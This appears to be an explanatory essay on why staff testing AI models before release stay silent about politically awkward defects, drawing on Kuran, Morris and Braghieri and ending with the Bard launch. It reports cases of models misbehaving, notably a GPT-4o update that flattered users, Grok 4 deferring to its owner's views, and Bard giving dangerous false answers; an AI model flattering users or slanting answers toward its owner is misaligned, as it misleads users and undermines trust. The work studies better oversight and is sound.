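# Preference falsification in internal AI model testing: how social risk distorts staff feedback, and what can be done about it

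## Internal testing and what a tester risks by reporting

Companies that develop AI models usually let their own employees use a new model before the public can. The employees write code with it, ask it questions, try to break it, and tell the people in charge what went wrong. The company weighs their reports alongside other test results when deciding whether to release the model. Staff can catch faults that automated tests miss, but the company learns of those faults only if staff report them. An employee who expects a report to harm, for instance, a friendship or their chance of promotion may keep quiet or say that the model seems fine. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" in 1987 for saying, because of what others might think, that something is fine while privately believing otherwise.

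### Dogfooding

In the software industry, "dogfooding" means using one's own company's product in daily work, before or alongside its public release. The word is short for "eating your own dog food", a phrase of uncertain origin. Harrison (2006), in *Eating Your Own Dog Food*, gave two stories. In one, the actor Lorne Greene advertised Alpo dog food on television in the 1980s (other accounts say the 1970s), in commercials that mentioned he fed it to his own dogs. In the other, the president of Kal Kan Pet Food ate a can of its product at each annual shareholders' meeting. The phrase caught on at Microsoft after 1988, when the manager Paul Maritz sent a test manager an email titled "Eating our own Dogfood", challenging him to get more people inside the company to use its networking software.

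Microsoft's development of Windows NT shows why the practice appealed to engineers. From 1991 the project's leader, Dave Cutler, insisted that his more than 200 developers work on machines running the latest daily version of the operating system they were writing. Early versions crashed often. A developer whose code broke the system knew it was holding up everyone else's work, and the embarrassment was a strong reason to fix the fault quickly.

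Real use also turns up faults that methodical testing misses. Coding Horror's *The Difficulty of Dogfooding* quotes the programmer Joel Spolsky, who took home his company's website-building program when he thought it was about three weeks from shipping. His team had opened every menu and checked that each item worked, but when he tried to build an actual site, he hit bugs that stopped him from continuing.

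Dogfooding has well-known weaknesses unrelated to fear. Staff know the product so well that they work around its faults without noticing, or they assume somebody else has already reported them.

AI companies have adopted the practice. Staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, call it "ant fooding" (Willison, 2026). In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, an interview with two members of the team behind the company's coding tool, Cat Wu said that Anthropic gives its products to all its staff before releasing them to the public, and that a feature must reach a set number of active users and a set level of retention inside the company before it ships. Employees don't have to speak up to affect these figures, because they can stop using a feature they dislike. But the figures don't show why they stopped, and they can miss faults that don't drive users away.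 For example, a model that wrote excellent code but slanted its answers about elections would probably keep most of its users in an engineering department.

### The checks between a finished model and its release

Staff use is one of several checks on a model. OpenAI listed its own checks in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published in May 2025 after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because the update flattered users. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) called these checks standard practice and said he would have described the same ones even if OpenAI had not.

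OpenAI begins with offline evaluations, in which it scores the model on prepared sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and other areas. A bad score appears whether or not anyone is willing to complain. But someone has to propose each test first, and asking for an evaluation of whether the model treats two parties' politicians alike can be as awkward as reporting a problem.

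Experienced staff next do spot checks, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". The testers are model designers who know the company's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave. They talk at length with the new model to judge whether its answers seem helpful, respectful and in line with that document. OpenAI acknowledged that this involves "judgment and taste". The check produces only what the testers choose to report, and they often have little evidence to support it. Lambert writes that it can be so hard to identify what is off about a strange model that testers doubt their own impressions. He adds that AI researchers are deeply inclined to trust a measurement over a gut feeling. A tester who reports an awkward suspicion therefore risks some credibility on a claim that may be impossible to prove.

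Safety evaluations can block a release. In 2025 they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It measured hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception, but mainly to track progress over time. It checked whether its most advanced models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. For big launches, the company describes this testing in a system card, a document published with the model. Like offline evaluations, these tests miss faults that nobody thought to score.

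Those advanced models also go through red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack the model. Red-teamers have to write down what they find, but finding failures is their job, so nobody wonders why they went looking. This protects them only when they report the kinds of failure they were assigned to find. A contractor assigned to extract weapons advice who notices a slant in the model's answers about immigration is in much the same position as any other employee, and has to consider how reporting it might affect their next contract.

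OpenAI runs small A/B tests last. It gives a few real users the new model and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers and patterns of use with those for the existing model. These users have no colleagues watching, so they risk nothing by pressing thumbs-down. But the totals show only whether people liked something, and people sometimes like answers that are faulty. OpenAI concluded, for example, that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

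The sequence has since become more formal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's development and use into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. While employees use the model, automated monitors check every use that involves tools, and the company examines the resulting alerts before public release. Testers therefore don't have to report problems that the monitors can detect. But the monitors are reportedly meant to catch unsafe actions, so an employee who thinks the model is unfair to one religion would probably still have to say so.

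Anthropic describes a similar process. Its head of product management told Axios that the company ran internal safety evaluations, internal red-teaming and adversarial testing by outsiders before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Customers with early access also influence which version the company ships, according to Anthropic's *Behind the model launch*. Formal risk assessments also draw on human opinion. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, their sources include consultation with internal and external experts, model evaluations and monitoring after release.

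### What a tester may do with an awkward finding

Suppose a tester asks a new model for jokes about the leaders of two political parties. The model writes a joke about one leader but declines to write one about the other. The tester thinks this is a fault and has several ways of dealing with it.

The fault is a politically awkward defect, one that may lead colleagues or superiors to draw conclusions about the politics, loyalty or motives of anyone who mentions it. If she complains about the missing joke, some of them will make assumptions about how she votes.

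She may close the window and file nothing. This is self-censorship: she has withheld what she knows, but she has told nobody anything false.

If her manager then asks in a meeting whether the model is ready, and she says yes while privately wanting to hold it back, she has falsified her preference. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes Kuran's definition of this as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". Her private preference is the one she would state without social pressure. Telling an exhausted colleague that his demonstration went well, to spare his feelings, is kindness rather than preference falsification, because she is not hiding her own motives.

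To make her "yes" convincing, she may add that she tried some political humour and noticed nothing odd. Kuran calls misrepresenting what one knows "knowledge falsification", and he sees it mostly as a support for preference falsification. In model testing it may well do the greater damage, because anyone who reads her false assurance in the notes will believe that a competent person checked political humour, whereas her silence would only have left the subject without reports.

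Suppose the tester was one of four people in the six-person meeting who had seen the same thing, and each took the others' silence for satisfaction. This is called pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately share a view but wrongly believe that the others do not.

Whether a tester speaks up depends partly on her team. Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members will not be punished for speaking up, asking for help or admitting error. In such a team, a junior tester can ask "is it supposed to do that?" in front of a director and expect an answer.

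### Why a crash is easier to report

A tester risks nothing by reporting a crash. Anyone can reproduce it, nobody will argue that the program should crash, and the report reveals nothing about the person who filed it. An AI may even handle the report. In Willison's interview, Wu described how a team can tell Claude Tag, an assistant that works in Slack, to watch a channel for bug reports, write a fix for each one and alert the engineer who last touched that code.

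Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate answers with what Lambert calls "forced diversity", and a tester who objected could have looked like an opponent of diversity in general. A tester who reports that a model gives worse medical advice to people with typically Black names risks sounding as if they are accusing whoever trained it of racism. A complaint about party politics marks the tester as a partisan. If a model repeats its owner's opinions on public controversies, a tester who calls this a defect is telling people whose jobs depend on the owner that his opinions do not belong in the model.

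Colleagues who all agree that a model should not freeze may still disagree about how it should answer a question on abortion, so a report about its answer is also easier to dispute. A written standard narrows the disagreement because the tester can cite a sentence from it instead of her own opinion.

Much of the ordinary work on a model's behaviour involves these subjects. Lambert, who had talked to the leaders of that work at several laboratories, wrote in 2025 that their more immediate problems were mostly about making models suitably permissive on sensitive topics.

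The reputational cost of a statement is what a person expects to lose in others' esteem, or in career, by making it. A tester's most immediate loss is her colleagues' goodwill, because her report may delay a launch they have worked on for months, and the person who trained the behaviour she reports may sit at the next desk. Her promotion also depends on what managers and peers think of her. Part of her pay may be shares that become hers only over several years, and she would lose the rest if she lost her job early. A delayed launch or a public row could also lower the value of everyone's shares. Changing jobs may not help, because few companies build the most advanced models, people move between them, and a hiring manager can easily telephone a former colleague.

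Open chat channels can add to the risk of reporting a problem. Wu recommended that companies keep most of their channels open to all staff so that Claude Tag can search them, and her colleague Thariq Shihipar described it looking through Slack for "who's been saying what" about a launch date. This openness is useful for getting work done and may well encourage people to report ordinary bugs, but it also makes an awkward complaint easy for any colleague to find a year later. Nothing in the interview suggests that anyone at Anthropic has suffered for making such a complaint.

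A tester may stay silent even if nobody has ever been penalized for reporting, because she acts on what she expects, and social pressure can be partly or even wholly imaginary. A director who would welcome a report never gets it if his staff expect him to resent it. Most of the benefit of reporting goes to other people, chiefly the model's users and the company. The tester's own benefit is avoiding the discomfort of pretending, which in Kuran's model is a real burden that weighs more on some people than on others. She may also wait for colleagues to speak first. A person's threshold is the number or share of colleagues who must already have spoken before that person will speak. One tester will raise the missing joke alone, while another will do so only after three others have.

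### Unseen, unsaid and overruled

Fear of reporting explains only some of the defects that reach the public. A defect is unseen if nobody in the company noticed it, unsaid if somebody noticed it but did not report it, and overruled if somebody reported it but the company released the model anyway. Each kind calls for a different remedy, and a company that mistakes one kind for another can put a lot of effort into the wrong remedy.

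Some defects go unnoticed because of who is testing and what they try. Lambert suggests that many people at the leading laboratories miss problems because they use cleverly written prompts or special versions of a model, so their experience differs from an average user's. Promising to protect whistleblowers does not help testers notice these defects. The company needs testers with different habits, languages and opinions, new evaluations, or people from outside. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an early "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to give feedback before launch.

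If testers noticed a defect but did not report it, adding more testers will help little, because the new ones face the same risks. The company has to make reporting less risky or ask questions in a way that does not expose the person answering. It can accept anonymous reports, where even the recipient does not know who wrote them. It can also accept confidential reports, where the recipient knows the tester's name and promises not to reveal it. How well confidential reporting works depends on how much testers trust the recipient to keep that promise.

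When testers report a defect and are overruled, the problem lies in the decision, and an anonymous channel would only collect more warnings for the same people to set aside. The company has to settle who can stop a release and on what evidence. OpenAI, for example, released the GPT-4o update even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, and later promised to let qualitative judgments block a launch.

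When testers see a colleague's warning overruled, they have less reason to report the next defect they find. If experienced staff never mention a kind of fault, newcomers do not learn to look for it, and eventually nobody notices it. Testers may also report a defect but understate it. One who believes that a model is politically biased may write that its tone is "a little uneven", and a manager may reasonably decide that an uneven tone is no reason to delay. The files will then show a minor complaint and a decision to proceed, but not the tester's more serious concern.

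When a tester reports a defect and is overruled, a message or ticket records it. If nobody noticed the defect, or someone noticed but didn't report it, there is no record, so someone investigating a bad release can't use the bug tracker to tell which happened. The investigator has to ask the testers what they noticed, and they may have the same reasons for keeping quiet as they had before the release.

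## Predicting which defects testers will keep to themselves

Before a release, a company can estimate which kinds of defect its testers would hesitate to mention. If the release goes badly, an investigator may never find out whether testers saw the defect responsible. Economists have studied this reluctance to speak up since the 1980s, mostly among voters, academics and people living under dictatorships. Their theories suggest that a few features of a defect make testers likely to stay silent about it.

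### What a tester weighs

Kuran gave his fullest account in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), which built on his 1987 paper about voters. He assumed that a person deciding what to say in public weighs three kinds of benefit. Intrinsic utility is what she gets from the group's decision. Reputational utility is what she gains or loses through other people's reactions to her statement. Expressive utility is the satisfaction of saying what she thinks. When she pretends, she loses that satisfaction and feels some resentment and humiliation. Pretending is harder for someone with strong views, so a tester who thinks a model is badly slanted will find praising it more unpleasant than a colleague with a mild reservation would.

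In Kuran's model, a citizen is one of millions, so nothing she says will noticeably change the policy. Her intrinsic utility is the same whether or not she speaks, so she only compares the discomfort of pretending with the penalty for being honest.

A tester is often in a different position. If she shows six people in a meeting that the model will joke about one party's leader and not the other's, somebody may fix it that afternoon. Intrinsic utility therefore stays in her calculation, multiplied by the chance that her report makes a difference. She speaks if

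*p × V + E > C*

where *p* is that chance, *V* is how much she values the fix, *E* is the expressive benefit of honesty and *C* is the reputational cost. Suppose that on some arbitrary scale *V* is 20, *E* is 2 and *C* is 5. A citizen whose *p* is close to zero compares 2 with 5 and keeps quiet. A tester who thinks she has a one-in-four chance of getting the fault fixed compares 7 with 5 and reports it. If she believes that management will launch on Tuesday whatever she says, and puts her chance at one in ten, she compares 4 with 5 and says nothing.

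If her report alone delays the launch, everyone knows whom to blame, so *C* may also rise with *p*. If she expects a colleague to report the same fault, *p* falls because her own report seems unnecessary. For politically awkward defects, *p* is probably low anyway, because colleagues can dispute whether the behaviour is a fault. Kuran's simplification therefore fits a complaint about abortion answers better than it fits a crash.

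### Ten testers and their thresholds

A complaint usually risks less damage to a tester's reputation as more people make it, so each tester has a threshold, the number of others who must complain before they will. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published the basic arithmetic in 1978, using the example of 100 people deciding whether to join a riot, and Kuran later applied similar reasoning to revolutions.

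Suppose ten testers all privately think a model is slanted, and their thresholds for complaining are one each of 0 through 9. The tester with threshold 0 complains without waiting for anyone. The tester with threshold 1 has now seen one complaint and adds a second, which is enough for the tester with threshold 2. The chain continues until all ten have complained.

Now raise the second tester's threshold from 1 to 2. Perhaps she is up for promotion this month. The first tester complains as before, but nobody is willing to go second, and the manager receives one complaint instead of ten. The average threshold has moved only from 4.5 to 4.6. A change of the same size elsewhere in the group has quite different effects:

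| Tester whose threshold rises by one | Change | Testers who complain |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 |
| First | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 to 2 | 1 |
| Sixth | 5 to 6 | 5 |
| Tenth | 9 to 10 | 9 |

All ten testers hold the same private opinion in every row, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many people think something is wrong. A single complaint could just as well come from a unanimous team in which one person was feeling cautious as from an eccentric employee, though a manager may assume the latter.

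The same arithmetic can produce many complaints at once. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran argued that East Europeans who hid their dislike of communist rule misled everyone, including themselves, about the chance of a successful uprising. Opposition could therefore grow very quickly in 1989 once enough people lost their fear. Kuran (1989) had pointed out that neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah of Iran to fall. In a company, one respected engineer's complaint might similarly lead others to speak up, and a manager might then wrongly conclude that the model had got worse that week.

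The example assumes that testers can see each other's complaints and have time to react to them. If reports go into a private form, everyone except the tester with threshold 0 will stay silent because they never see anyone else complain. A three-day testing period may also end before all ten people in a chain have spoken up. Kuran doubted that anyone could predict the timing of revolutions, because nobody can observe the thresholds. A company can't observe them either, but it can ask what makes a particular complaint socially risky.

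### How an honest report comes to look biased

In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, the economist Glenn Loury (1994) traced the social penalty for speaking to what listeners infer about the speaker. People who share a group's values mostly want to stay in good standing with it, so if the group shuns anyone who talks in a certain way, they will avoid talking that way. A listener who knows nothing else about someone who does talk that way can then reasonably conclude that this person is less likely to share the group's values. This can happen without anyone being malicious or stupid. As more of the loyal members go quiet, the suspicion about those who still speak becomes better founded.

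*Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, by the economist Roi Orzach (2025), quotes one of Loury's examples, the debate over boycotting South Africa under apartheid. Whether a boycott would work was a technical question, but people committed to justice were not supposed to get "entangled in arcane technical arguments" about it. Loury (1993) also discussed Philipp Jenninger, the president of West Germany's parliament, who gave a speech in 1988 marking fifty years since the Nazi pogrom of November 1938. Jenninger tried to explain why so many Germans had supported Hitler, instead of keeping to the customary phrases, and resigned the next day. Loury concluded that people will often choose correct-sounding, empty words when a serious discussion would raise doubts about their morals. In testing notes, "tone a little uneven" may be such a phrase.

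Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) models the idea as a game between an adviser and a decision maker. In its example, the adviser is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. She may lie to the policy maker even though she wants him to know the truth.

In this version of the game, the adviser is a tester and the decision maker is a release manager. The model is equally likely to be fair or slanted against the Blue party. The tester forms an impression that is right three times out of four, but she can't prove what she saw. The manager thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she is honest and wants what he wants. Otherwise she is a Blue partisan, who wants him to shift the model as far as possible in Blue's favour whatever the truth is. She tells him "slanted" or "fair", and he decides how much to change the model.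 Later he learns the truth, revises his opinion of her, and asks her advice on a second question.

Morris solves the game backwards. On the second question, the tester has no future reputation to protect, so an honest tester tells the truth and a partisan always says "slanted". The manager pays more attention to a complaint from someone he trusts, so both kinds of tester want to reach the second question with a good reputation. An honest tester wants a good reputation even if she cares nothing for popularity or promotion, because without it the manager will ignore her good advice.

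On the first question, suppose that an honest tester tells the truth as she sees it and a partisan always says "slanted". Only an honest tester says "fair", so saying it raises the manager's trust in her from 50 to 100 per cent. If a tester says "slanted", his trust drops to 20 per cent if she is wrong and to 43 per cent even if she is right, because an honest tester spots a slant only three times in four, while a partisan complains every time.

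An honest tester who sees a slant must therefore choose between a better decision now and more influence later. With these numbers, Morris's formulas imply that she stops reliably telling the truth once the later question matters to her about twelve times as much as the present one. The "later question" can stand for every release she will ever advise on, so she could plausibly give it that much weight. Morris also shows that his result for the first question holds whatever her reason for valuing her reputation, so concern for her friendships or her next promotion counts too.

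Once honest testers start saying "fair" about slanted models, the manager learns less from that answer and has more reason to suspect that a tester who complains is a partisan. The partisan then gains less by complaining, since the manager won't believe her. If reputation matters enough to testers, the manager ends up learning nothing from what a tester says, either about whether the model is slanted or about whether the tester is a partisan. Even an honest tester who finds the model fair can't convince him that it is.

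Two of Morris's assumptions help predict when testers will stay silent, because his result changes without them. The first is that suspicion runs in one known direction. If the manager thinks a tester is equally likely to be a Blue or a Red partisan, and the tester has only two possible things to say, honest reporting can survive. Silence is therefore more likely in a company where everyone suspects the same bias than in one with vocal partisans on both sides. The second is that the present decision is fairly unimportant compared with later ones. Testers are therefore more likely to withhold small awkward faults than large ones, although many small slants can add up to a large one.

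Concern for reputation can suppress honest advice, but it can also restrain a real partisan and help the manager identify partisans. Any of these effects can be the largest, so Morris doesn't conclude that managers should ignore who is speaking.

His adviser can't prove what she saw, but a tester can often save a transcript. Orzach studied advisers with verifiable evidence, which they can hide but can't invent, and found that they may still hide it. Whether they do depends on who is likely to have such evidence. Suppose that half the testers are partisans, and that 60 per cent of partisans look for slanted answers about immigration but only 20 per cent of the others do. If everyone who finds a slanted answer reports it, three out of four of those reports come from partisans. The transcript proves that the model is slanted, but it also makes the manager wonder why the tester was asking about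 immigration.

If testers care enough about their reputations, both honest and partisan testers will withhold evidence of this kind, even when they and the manager would all prefer that he act on it. The problem goes away if unbiased testers are more likely to find the evidence, or if the tester commits before looking to disclose the result. A fault that turns up while someone is drafting an email should therefore be easier to report than one that appears only after forty prompts about immigration.

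Orzach cites a survey in which nearly two-thirds of psychology professors said that researchers could not mention some empirically supported conclusions without punishment. In the same survey, 91 per cent said they were at least somewhat likely to self-censor in their publications. These figures are self-reported and don't measure how much evidence was withheld.

### What students said in private and in public

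Luca Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, tested the theory on students at two Californian universities. He asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how much they agreed with statements on subjects such as reparations for slavery, Confederate statues and illegal immigration. He had found out beforehand which answers students considered more acceptable on campus. For comparison, he included statements on dull subjects, such as import tariffs and abolishing the penny.

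Braghieri assigned students at random to one of two sets of instructions. One group read that their answers were completely anonymous. The other read that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers, and that the laboratory's system already contained their names. In the last of three rounds, the screen also displayed each student's first and last name, but Braghieri removed all names before he shared anything. The rounds ran between 2019 and 2023, and the final sample had 1,699 students, according to his online appendix.

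Braghieri (2021) reported the first round in a working paper of the same title. Students who expected an audience gave answers 0.24 standard deviations closer to the acceptable end of the scale than the anonymous group did. That is about half a point, or a quarter of the gap between liberal students and everyone else. Answers about tariffs and pennies did not differ significantly between the groups. Braghieri also asked whether it is acceptable for students to disrupt a controversial speaker's lecture. About 30 per cent of the anonymous group said it was, compared with roughly 40 per cent of those who expected an audience.

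Adding the later rounds roughly halved the overall shift, to 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations across all three rounds, depending on which statement Braghieri left out. The shifts on single statements were small, from 0.11 to 0.33 of a point, and none was significant at the 5 per cent level after he corrected for testing so many at once.

The loss of information was larger than these averages suggest. Braghieri tried to predict from the answers which students in the last round called themselves Democrats. Given a randomly chosen Democrat and a randomly chosen other student, predictions from the anonymous answers would pick out the Democrat 82 per cent of the time, and predictions from the public answers 75 per cent. According to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Bocconi University, where Braghieri teaches, public statements were 30 to 50 per cent less informative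 than private ones by a broader statistical measure.

He explains that a small average shift can do this much damage because some people care a great deal about their image and others hardly at all. An answer of 7 may come from someone who means 7 or from someone who means 4. If everybody exaggerated by one point, a listener could subtract one point and recover the truth. The shift was larger among moderates and conservatives in the first round, and among independents and Republicans in the last. A manager can't correct her testers' reports by assuming that every complaint is 10 per cent worse than it sounds, because she doesn't know which testers have softened theirs.

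Braghieri then tested how well other students allowed for the distortion, paying them for accuracy. In a 2020 trial, they saw the public answers and two examples of how public and private answers compared, and they estimated the private averages fairly well. But most failed to see that political views explained whose answers had shifted, and many wrongly guessed that white and male students had shifted most. In the final version, 656 students were given no such examples. They tended to take public statements at face value unless the question drew their attention to social image, in which case they overestimated how much their peers had distorted their answers.

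Other experiments also had mixed results. In Brownback, Burke and Gagnon-Bartsch's *Inference from Biased Polls* (2023), people were sensibly sceptical of others' flattering claims about their own behaviour, but did not adjust their scepticism to the direction or size of the exaggeration. *Deliberative Discourse and Information Transmission Under Social Pressure* (2024) reports two online discussion experiments in which observers judged private opinion most accurately when the social incentives were strongest, and less accurately when people kept quiet because they had nothing original to add. A release manager may well realize that staff are nervous about race or party politics, but may not realize that eight people skipped a bug report because they assumed a ninth had filed it.

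Braghieri's students risked only the opinion of strangers on campus, whereas a tester may risk her job, which suggests a larger effect in the workplace. But a tester's employer relies on her to find faults, and nobody relied on the students for that, so the effect could also be smaller. His experiment supports the general mechanism, but a company can't use it to estimate what share of its own testers will keep quiet.

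### Silence without fear

Many people have no settled private opinion to reveal or hide, though these theories assume they do. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that a large share of survey answers are close to random, because people will answer questions they have never thought about. A tester who tells a friend that a model is slanted and later tells her manager that it isn't may have changed her mind after trying more prompts. Anonymous answers aren't necessarily truthful either, and Braghieri notes that almost all of his analysis works without assuming that the anonymous group told the truth.

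Some testers say nothing because they don't care whether a chatbot will joke about politicians. Others doubt their own judgment, and from the outside they look the same as testers who are afraid to speak. That doubt can be reasonable. If nine competent people have used a model for a week without complaint, a tenth who thinks something is off should probably lower her confidence somewhat.

A company can distinguish fear from indifference by comparing what testers say when they can and can't be identified. Frightened testers say more when nobody can identify them, mainly on sensitive subjects, while indifferent testers have nothing to add. Braghieri included dull statements to compare with sensitive ones, and a company can do the same if it uses suitable methods for measuring private views. Without this comparison, it could attribute any silence to fear, even when testers are silent because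 the model has nothing wrong with it.

### Opposite suspicions at two companies

At a company that is proud of its commitment to diversity, a tester may find that an image generator shows medieval European kings as people of various races. If she reports it, colleagues may suspect that she dislikes diversity. Testers of Google's Gemini could have faced the same suspicion. Morris's conditions hold here: colleagues suspect bias against diversity rather than bias in favor of it, she will need their trust next month, and whether the pictures count as a fault is partly a matter of judgment. She would have much less trouble reporting that the same generator draws every surgeon as a white man.

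At a company whose owner campaigns against diversity programmes, the social risks are probably reversed. The tester can easily report the medieval kings, and may even earn some credit for it, but the white surgeons are harder to mention.

A tester at the second company also has to worry about seeming disloyal to a particular person. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt, the text a developer gives a model before each conversation, and he thought the behaviour was probably unintended. xAI later explained that when someone asked Grok for its opinion,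 it reasoned that an AI has none, and so looked for what xAI or Musk had said to match the company. xAI said that it had changed the prompts.

xAI's explanation did not mention whether any employee had noticed the behaviour before release. Staff may never have asked the model for its opinion in those words, or may have done so without looking at its searches, so the case isn't evidence that anyone at xAI kept quiet. It does show what a socially risky report would look like. A tester would have had excellent proof, since the searches were visible on the screen. But she would also have been telling colleagues that the model should not defer to the company's owner, and some of them might have thought that it should.

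Hauk and Ortega (2023), in *Political Correctness and Elite Prestige*, analyse a society in which the prestige of accepted opinions depends on the prestige of the elite. Dissenters speak less when their peers are silent and when the elite is widely admired, which makes elite misconduct harder to detect. An admired founder may therefore hear fewer objections than an unpopular one, even if he punishes nobody.

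Evidence can reduce the social risk of reporting a defect at both kinds of company. In *Justifying Dissent*, liberals were more willing to post a tweet opposing the movement to defund the police when the tweet implied that they had first read credible scientific evidence. Readers also thought them less prejudiced and punished them less. In similar experiments, this also made it easier for conservatives to express anti-immigrant views. A tester who can say "the specification requires equal treatment and here are fifty paired prompts" has a respectable reason for objecting, but a tester who objects to the model's tone may have nothing to cite.

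### Rating defects by expected reputational cost

A company can use these findings to rank kinds of defect before testing begins. It should start with a list of concrete failures, such as "jokes about one party's leader only", because a heading like "political bias" covers complaints with very different costs. Several people from different teams then score each failure separately, giving 0 for no, 1 for somewhat and 2 for yes on four questions:

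1. Would colleagues here draw an unwelcome conclusion about the politics, loyalty or motives of whoever reported it?
2. Would a tester find it only by going looking for it?
3. Would she struggle to prove it, or to cite a written rule that it breaks?
4. Would the report threaten the work, pay or opinions of someone with power over her?

The scores might come out like this:

| Defect | Company | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total |
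|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes during long answers | Any | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flatters users slightly too much | Any | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Jokes about one party's leader only | Mostly supports one party | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Shows medieval kings as racially mixed | Proud of its diversity work | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Shows medieval kings as racially mixed | Owner opposes diversity programmes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
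| Looks up the owner's opinions before answering | Outspoken owner | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

The totals rank defects only roughly, because nobody has shown that the four questions deserve equal weight, and a single 2 on the first question may be enough to silence a cautious tester. The raters should discuss any defect on which their scores differ widely, since a manager who gives it 0 may never have faced the worries that lead a junior contractor to give it 2. Raters have reputations to protect too, so they should score what they think a typical colleague would expect, and submit their scores before seeing anyone else's.

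The company then compares the ranking with its bug tracker. If testers filed thirty reports about freezing and none about the owner's opinions, the thirty reports are good evidence about freezing. The lack of reports about the owner is much weaker evidence that the model ignores his opinions, and how much weaker depends on the probability that the silence hides a defect. The company should use its anonymous questions and assigned tests on the high-scoring defects first. It should score the list again when the owner, the staff's politics or the subject of the latest public controversy changes, because these can change which complaints are risky to make.

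## Finding out why a known defect reached release

A company can use a ranking of awkward defects to predict where staff may keep quiet. After a bad release, it needs to find out what happened with one specific defect, and by then everyone involved knows the outcome. Many of them will also have a reason to prefer one explanation, because staff won't want to have kept quiet and managers won't want to have been warned and done nothing.

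### Four questions for a post-mortem

An investigation of a model defect, which software engineers would call a post-mortem, needs to establish who saw the defect before release, who mentioned it and where, who read those comments, and what managers then decided. The investigator should read the records before interviewing anyone because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to remember it as more predictable than it was.

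The investigator first describes the defect as a tester would have seen it, such as "asked for a pope, the model drew a woman", and avoids any name newspapers later gave it. She ignores anything written after the release and asks the company to stop automatically deleting old chats. She should not report to anyone who approved the launch.

To find out who saw the defect, she needs the logs of staff prompts and model answers from testing. A faulty answer in the logs must have appeared on someone's screen, but that person may not have noticed the fault. If the logs contain no faulty answers, she should run the prompts that trigger the defect on the version staff were using, which may have differed from the public one. Dated test notes and screenshots can fill some gaps in the logs.

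Then she interviews the testers, including those who have left. Former staff no longer need a promotion, but they may still own shares, have signed an agreement not to criticize the company, or bear a grudge. A tester who felt vaguely uneasy in April may sincerely remember in June having spotted the fault. Testers who fear blame may remember nothing. Asking what they did next helps, because actions are more likely than feelings to have left evidence.

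To find out who spoke up, the investigator has to search bug trackers, team chats, emails, feedback forms and meeting notes for the words testers would have used at the time. A search for "sycophancy" won't find a complaint that "the tone is a bit much". But almost any complaint looks like a warning once the product has failed. The investigator can test for this by mixing complaints about the failed release with complaints about earlier ones, removing names and dates, and asking two colleagues to rate how serious each one sounds. If testers wrote "feels off" before eight of the last ten launches, and only one of those eight went badly, the phrase gave managers little reason to stop that launch.

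Direct evidence of preference falsification is two contradictory records from before the release. For example, a tester might have approved the model on a form, then messaged a friend an hour later that she wasn't going to be the one to bring up the politics. Her saying months later that she was afraid is weaker evidence, but still useful. The investigator can invite testers to share such messages but shouldn't search private chats without permission, or staff will be less candid in them next time.

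Ticket assignments, forwarded emails, attendance lists and view counts help establish who read a warning. A document's version history can be even more useful, because it can show whether a manager softened the warning before passing it on. Having access to a message doesn't mean that someone read or understood it, which is easy to forget in hindsight. A director who belongs to forty chat channels, for example, has probably missed most of what people write there.

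Finally, the investigator should establish what managers decided, using the launch approval, the minutes, the test results they had in front of them and any pass marks they had set in advance. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written after OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, lists open questions that would suit most investigations of this kind, including what the company already knew about the risk, who authorized the release, what score the model had to reach, and what the company did about internal reports. People tend to judge a decision by its result, so the investigator should also ask whether the same evidence would have stopped any earlier launch. A manager who released a model with excellent scores and one vague complaint may have made a reasonable decision, even though the release went badly.

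She can then label the defect unseen, unsaid or overruled, or use more than one label if different testers did different things. In the four cases below, "high" confidence means that dated documents support the label or that the company and its staff agree on the main facts. "Medium" means one side has given a detailed account that nobody has contradicted, and "low" means the label depends on anonymous claims or inference.

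### Bard, March 2023

Google opened its chatbot Bard to some users on 21 March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had asked its employees to test Bard first, and their feedback was blunt. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, quotes screenshots of their discussion. One employee called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third thought its answers about scuba diving could kill someone. In February an employee had written to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

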